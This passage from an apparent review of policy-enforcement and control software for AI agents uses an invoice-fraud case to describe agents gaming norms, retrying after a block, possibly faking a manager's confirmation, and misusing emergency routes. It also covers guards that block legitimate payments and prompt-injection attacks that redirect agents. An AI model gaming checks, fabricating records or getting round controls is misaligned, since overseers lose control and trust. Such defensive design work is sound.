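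NIST's enforcement software would give the same result even with a perfect translation, because it cannot check conditions. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving out conditional permissions, so that the software refuses those actions, while conditional prohibitions apply all the time. The reviewer could then never release a payment. The software also treats "must" as "may", so the clerk would be allowed but not required to pay. The firm would have to check the 10 days and the due date elsewhere, probably in its payment system.

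In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) translated policies directly into rules that allow or block an agent's tool calls. Five passes over an airline's customer-service policy produced 79 candidate rules, and five over a retailer's produced 53. Structural defects affected 37% of the airline's rules and 13% of the retailer's. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, which also blocked the two tools that perform authentication. A program found such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools. It then repaired or removed the defective rules and merged duplicates, leaving 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the retailer.

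A different mistake passed these checks. A phone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, and the model turned this into a rule against sending requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues show that replaying the rule over recorded conversations reveals the mistake, because it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully. Before switching on its own rules, a firm could replay them over last year's invoices.

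Vague policy terms are harder to handle. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains how Open Policy Agent, a common policy engine, reaches a decision. The calling program supplies structured data, and the engine compares fields, such as one that shows whether somebody recorded a human review. It does not create missing fields, and it cannot decide whether work meets a requirement written in prose.

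The fraud rule needs only one field, the date the supplier's bank details last changed. Some norms, such as fair treatment of suppliers, have no such field. For these, the firm should write down whether it relies on a checkable substitute, a person's judgement or advice in the prompt, because gaps are easy to overlook. The NOMOS compiler extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12.

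### Searching a policy library for contradictions

Once a firm has collected its policies, it can use a language model to look for contradictions among them. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) tried this on the policies of a US police department, about 84 documents with nearly 20,000 sections. The test set contained 302 pairs of sections, of which 26 conflicted. Models assigned most of the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones.

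The better of the two systems recognized 88.5% of conflicting pairs when it was given them directly. When it had to find the pairs itself, it found 16 of the 26 (61.5%). Only about 40% of the conflicts it reported were real, so a reviewer would read about three false reports for every two correct ones.

Conflicting rules are hard to find because they may have few words in common. One of the department's rules says that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty, while another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs. A search for similar passages did not pair these rules. It could easily miss the invoice conflict too, since one rule is about paying by a due date and the other is about releasing money after a change of bank details.

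Even a model given both rules might not report a conflict. Baker and colleagues define a conflict as two requirements that cannot both be satisfied, and the firm can satisfy both of these for most invoices. Li and colleagues' method is better suited to such cases because it searches sequences of events for circumstances in which two rules contradict each other.

Other tests also suggest that a single search is not enough. *LegalWiz* (2025) used generated legal documents with planted contradictions. A language model working alone found 76.3% of the contradictions within a document, and 74.4% of its reports were correct. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared several combinations of model and prompt on ten privacy policies. The combinations reported 31 contradictions on average, compared with five from an older tool, but none seems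 to have found every contradiction.

The firm has to search for problems again whenever a policy changes, but the computing costs little. Baker and colleagues scanned almost the whole library in five minutes for 13 dollars with the weaker of their systems. They estimate that the better one would take about an hour and cost 40 to 80 dollars to check one document against all the others. Staff time is likely to cost more. The results of the quick scan also change after each edit, so the number of reported problems may stay the same even when staff have fixed some.

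### Roles, accounts and "deny overrides"

Many firms already have software that attaches rules to roles. Under role-based access control, an administrator assigns permissions to roles and roles to user accounts. A separation-of-duties rule lists roles that one account may not combine. A static rule prevents an account from having conflicting roles at all, while a dynamic rule only prevents it from using them in the same session.

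OperA's conflict relation resembles the dynamic form and has the same weakness, because an agent can request a payment in one role, then switch roles and release it. The firm should therefore use the static form and also bar every account from releasing a payment it requested.

Separation of duties in access-control software serves the same purpose as role incompatibility in MOISE+. The main difference is that MOISE+ keeps two roles apart unless the designer declares them compatible, whereas access-control software usually lets an account combine any roles that the administrator has not listed as exclusive. The software also applies these restrictions to accounts, not agents, so a program that holds the credentials for two accounts can act in both roles even if they are listed as exclusive.

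Policy engines also need a rule for cases where one policy permits an action and another forbids it. XACML, an established standard for access policies, offers an option called "deny overrides", under which a single denial overrides any number of permissions. NGAC has this priority built in. In the invoice case, the reviewer has a general permission to release money, but the fraud rule forbids it for 10 days, so the engine correctly blocks the release without anyone having to assign weights as in MOISE-Inst.

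However, deny overrides does not settle the conflict with the due date. It ranks a prohibition above a permission, and the reviewer could have complied with both by not releasing the money. The clerk's duty to pay is not a permission, and the engine does not record the clerk's failure to fulfil it. The rules that NGAC calls obligations are automatic responses to events, such as sending data to a billing system after a student registers, rather than duties. Deny overrides also applies regardless of a ban's importance, so a trivial or forgotten ban blocks urgent payments until somebody removes it.

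Other systems rank their policies or leave the decision to a person. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that pauses before an agent uses a sensitive tool and waits for approval. If several policies match, the one with the highest priority applies. In the *Policy-as-Skill* (2026) benchmark, the correct response to each of the 150 policy conflicts is to send it for human review. A firm can do both, ranking norms where it foresees a conflict and sending all other conflicts to a manager.

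### Checking an action before it takes effect

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks, before an agent's proposed action is executed, whether the agent's role allows it and whether it satisfies the firm's policies and financial limits. The program then approves, revises or blocks the action, or escalates it to a higher authority, and records the decision. The paper cites MOISE as part of the tradition it adapts.

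The control layer was tested on a seller agent that bargained with 50 simulated buyers. Some buyers invented stories of hardship to get a lower price, while others tried to obtain bank details or trick the agent into issuing refunds. The seller could not accept less than $90, and the buyer could not pay more than $120. With GPT-5.4 and no control layer, the seller committed a violation in 88% of runs and reached an agreement that broke no rule in 12%. With the layer, there were no violations, and 96% of runs ended in such an agreement.

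A separate set of runs compared six versions of the system:

| Version | Runs with a violation | Agreements that broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Price limit only | 42% | 50% |
| Checks that only block | 0% | 62% |
| Control layer without revision | 0% | 60% |
| Full control layer | 0% | 94% |

The absence of violations is not very surprising, since the layer appears to check the same limits that define a violation. The gain from revision is more informative. If the seller offers 85 dollars, the layer changes the price to 90 and the bargaining continues. Shi and colleagues call this step escalation, but no person took part in the experiment. They acknowledge that they did not test a buyer who works out the rule and always holds out for the minimum price.

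Revising an invoice payment would mean changing its date. If the reviewer proposed releasing the money on day 26, the software could schedule the release for day 35 instead. Curtailment could not do this, because it can only narrow a norm. But the revised payment would miss the due date, so somebody would have to decide beforehand that the delay is acceptable.

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS by measuring violations of a separate set of handwritten rules, rather than the system's own. With NOMOS, the airline agent broke a rule in 2.6% of its changes to bookings and other records, down from 66.3%. The retail agent's rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent's starting rate is 36.8% if one customer confirmation can cover several changes. Neither agent completed significantly fewer tasks with NOMOS.

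### When the check stops legitimate work

False blocks were much more common in a different set of tests. Yu and colleagues also wrote policies to protect agents from attackers who plant instructions in documents and messages. Most of the resulting rules stopped an agent from acting on a recipient, address or file that the user had not named. At most 3.6% of attacks succeeded in any of the four areas, but the same rules also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

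| Area | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team chat | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The rules hindered agents most when they had to learn from what they read whom to contact or what to change. A payables clerk has to do this because account numbers arrive on invoices. In one banking task, the rules blocked payment of a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

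A firm should check the account number against its supplier register, not against what a user has said, and require an approved invoice for the same supplier and amount. In 8 of 288 attacks on the banking agent, the attacker's instructions led it to pay someone already in the transaction history, which the rules allowed.

Code that guards individual tools can also be too strict. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested ready-made guards for an airline agent. With the guards, the agent's success rate rose from 87% to 97% on tasks where it had to prevent a forbidden change, but fell from 43% to 21% on tasks where it had to make a permitted one.

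A firm can instead train a second model to judge proposed actions. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a guard rejected fewer legitimate requests than an agent with the policy in its prompt, and reduced successful attacks by 40% to 44%. More than half of the previously successful attacks would still succeed, so a trained guard alone is not enough for payments the firm cannot reverse.

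### Duties that a filter cannot secure

A check on proposed actions cannot make the clerk request a release, and many company rules require steps like this. By Kang and colleagues' count, procedural requirements make up 67% of an airline's policy, 98% of a phone company's and nearly all of a retailer's. *PolicyGuard* (2026) notes that guards without access to the conversation cannot check whether an agent has followed a procedure.

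PolicyGuide turns a policy into a graph of steps. A second model tracks each request's progress through the graph and gives the agent its next step. The arrangement works much like the plan in MOISE+, except that a model judges whether each step is complete. The share of phone-company tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. The gains were smaller for airline tasks, from 46% to 62%, and for retail tasks, from 60% to 61%.

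The reminders have two weaknesses that matter for payments. They arrive mainly when a user writes to the agent, so a clerk whose session ended on day 25 would get none on day 35. They are also only advice. The software intercepts the first unauthorized change after a user's message, but an agent that immediately tries again can make the change.

To make sure the clerk fulfils its duty to pay, the firm needs a record of the debt and its due date, and a timer that runs outside the agent. The timer can restart the clerk when payment becomes possible and alert somebody who will pay if the clerk still does not.

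### The invoice case as a specification

The firm can now write its rules for the invoice case on one page. Marta Ruiz and Jonas Weber are invented managers.

| Line | Rule | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Roles | Payables clerk and fraud reviewer (agents); finance manager (Marta Ruiz, deputy Jonas Weber) | MOISE+ |
| 2. Incompatibility | No agent or account may be both clerk and reviewer. Neither agent can edit the supplier register | MOISE+, OperA; access control |
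| 3. Plan | Somebody approves the invoice, the reviewer releases the money, and the clerk pays | MOISE+ |
| 4. Prompt handling | The clerk requests a release within a day of approval, and the reviewer answers within a day | OperA's interaction contracts |
| 5. Due date | The clerk pays each approved invoice by its due date | OMNI |
| 6. Fraud rule | Software allows a release only to the account in the register, and only if its number is at least 10 days old or a manager has confirmed it with the supplier | Electronic institutions; exception as a choice in a MOISE+ plan |
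| 7. Definition | Any new account number in the register counts as a change. Restoring the old number after a false change does not | Situated artificial institutions |
| 8. Priority | Line 6 outranks line 5. If it delays a payment past the due date, the clerk must pay within a day of release and incurs no sanction | MOISE-Inst; repair from the 2019 model of norms |
| 9. Escalation | If the earliest release date is after the due date, or the clerk misses a deadline, software alerts Ruiz, and then Weber if Ruiz does not answer within a day | Timeouts in electronic institutions; side effects in OMNI |
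| 10. Log | Software records each request, refusal, alert and decision, with the line that applied | Governance graph; Organizational Control Layer |

Line 2 keeps the agents out of the supplier register because line 6 depends on that register. In Abdullah X's experiment, the guard that relied on an editable record blocked agents in 32 episodes, and in 8 of these the agent still committed a violation later. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses "norm avoidance" for the related problem of a learning agent gaming its norms.

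Line 6 requires proof that the account number is old enough, instead of forbidding a release after a recent change. The two versions differ when the date is missing. Yu and colleagues explain that a rule requiring a fact blocks the action when that fact is missing, while a rule forbidding the action in certain circumstances allows it.

The managers can confirm an account or accept a delay, but they cannot waive line 6. The confirmation must come from a manager's own account, because an agent under pressure to finish might otherwise record a confirmation that never happened, much as the agents in Unfinished-Bench misused emergency routes.

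If a manager approves the invoice on day 20, line 4 gets it paid by day 22 and no conflict arises. Suppose instead that the approval comes on day 24. The clerk requests a release on day 25, just after the supplier's account number has changed. The software makes this entry in the log:

*Day 25. Invoice 17, supplier 8, 12,000 euros, due on day 30. Software refused the release under line 6 because the account number changed today. Earliest release without confirmation: day 35. Software alerted Marta Ruiz under line 9. No violation by the clerk (line 8).*

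Ruiz calls the supplier on the phone number the firm had before the change. If the supplier confirms the new account, the reviewer can release the money and the clerk can pay on time. If the supplier knows nothing about the change, the firm restores the old account number and pays that account by day 30. Line 7 prevents the correction from starting another 10-day wait. If Ruiz cannot reach the supplier, the firm waits until day 35. The timer then restarts both agents, and the clerk has until day 36 to pay.

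People still have to keep the specification up to date. Each line should cite the policy sentence it comes from and name the department responsible, as OMNI's links from procedures to norms suggest. Then, if the risk department shortens the wait to 5 days, someone can change line 6 and replay the past year's invoices. Exceptions will need particular attention. Alcaraz observes that designers often have to write norms by hand, and that working out when a norm should not apply may be even harder.

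The replay would also show how many alerts Ruiz would have received. If there were several a day, Ruiz might start to approve them without calling anyone. The firm could avoid most of them by having an employee confirm every new account number with the supplier on the day it arrives, whether or not an invoice is due.
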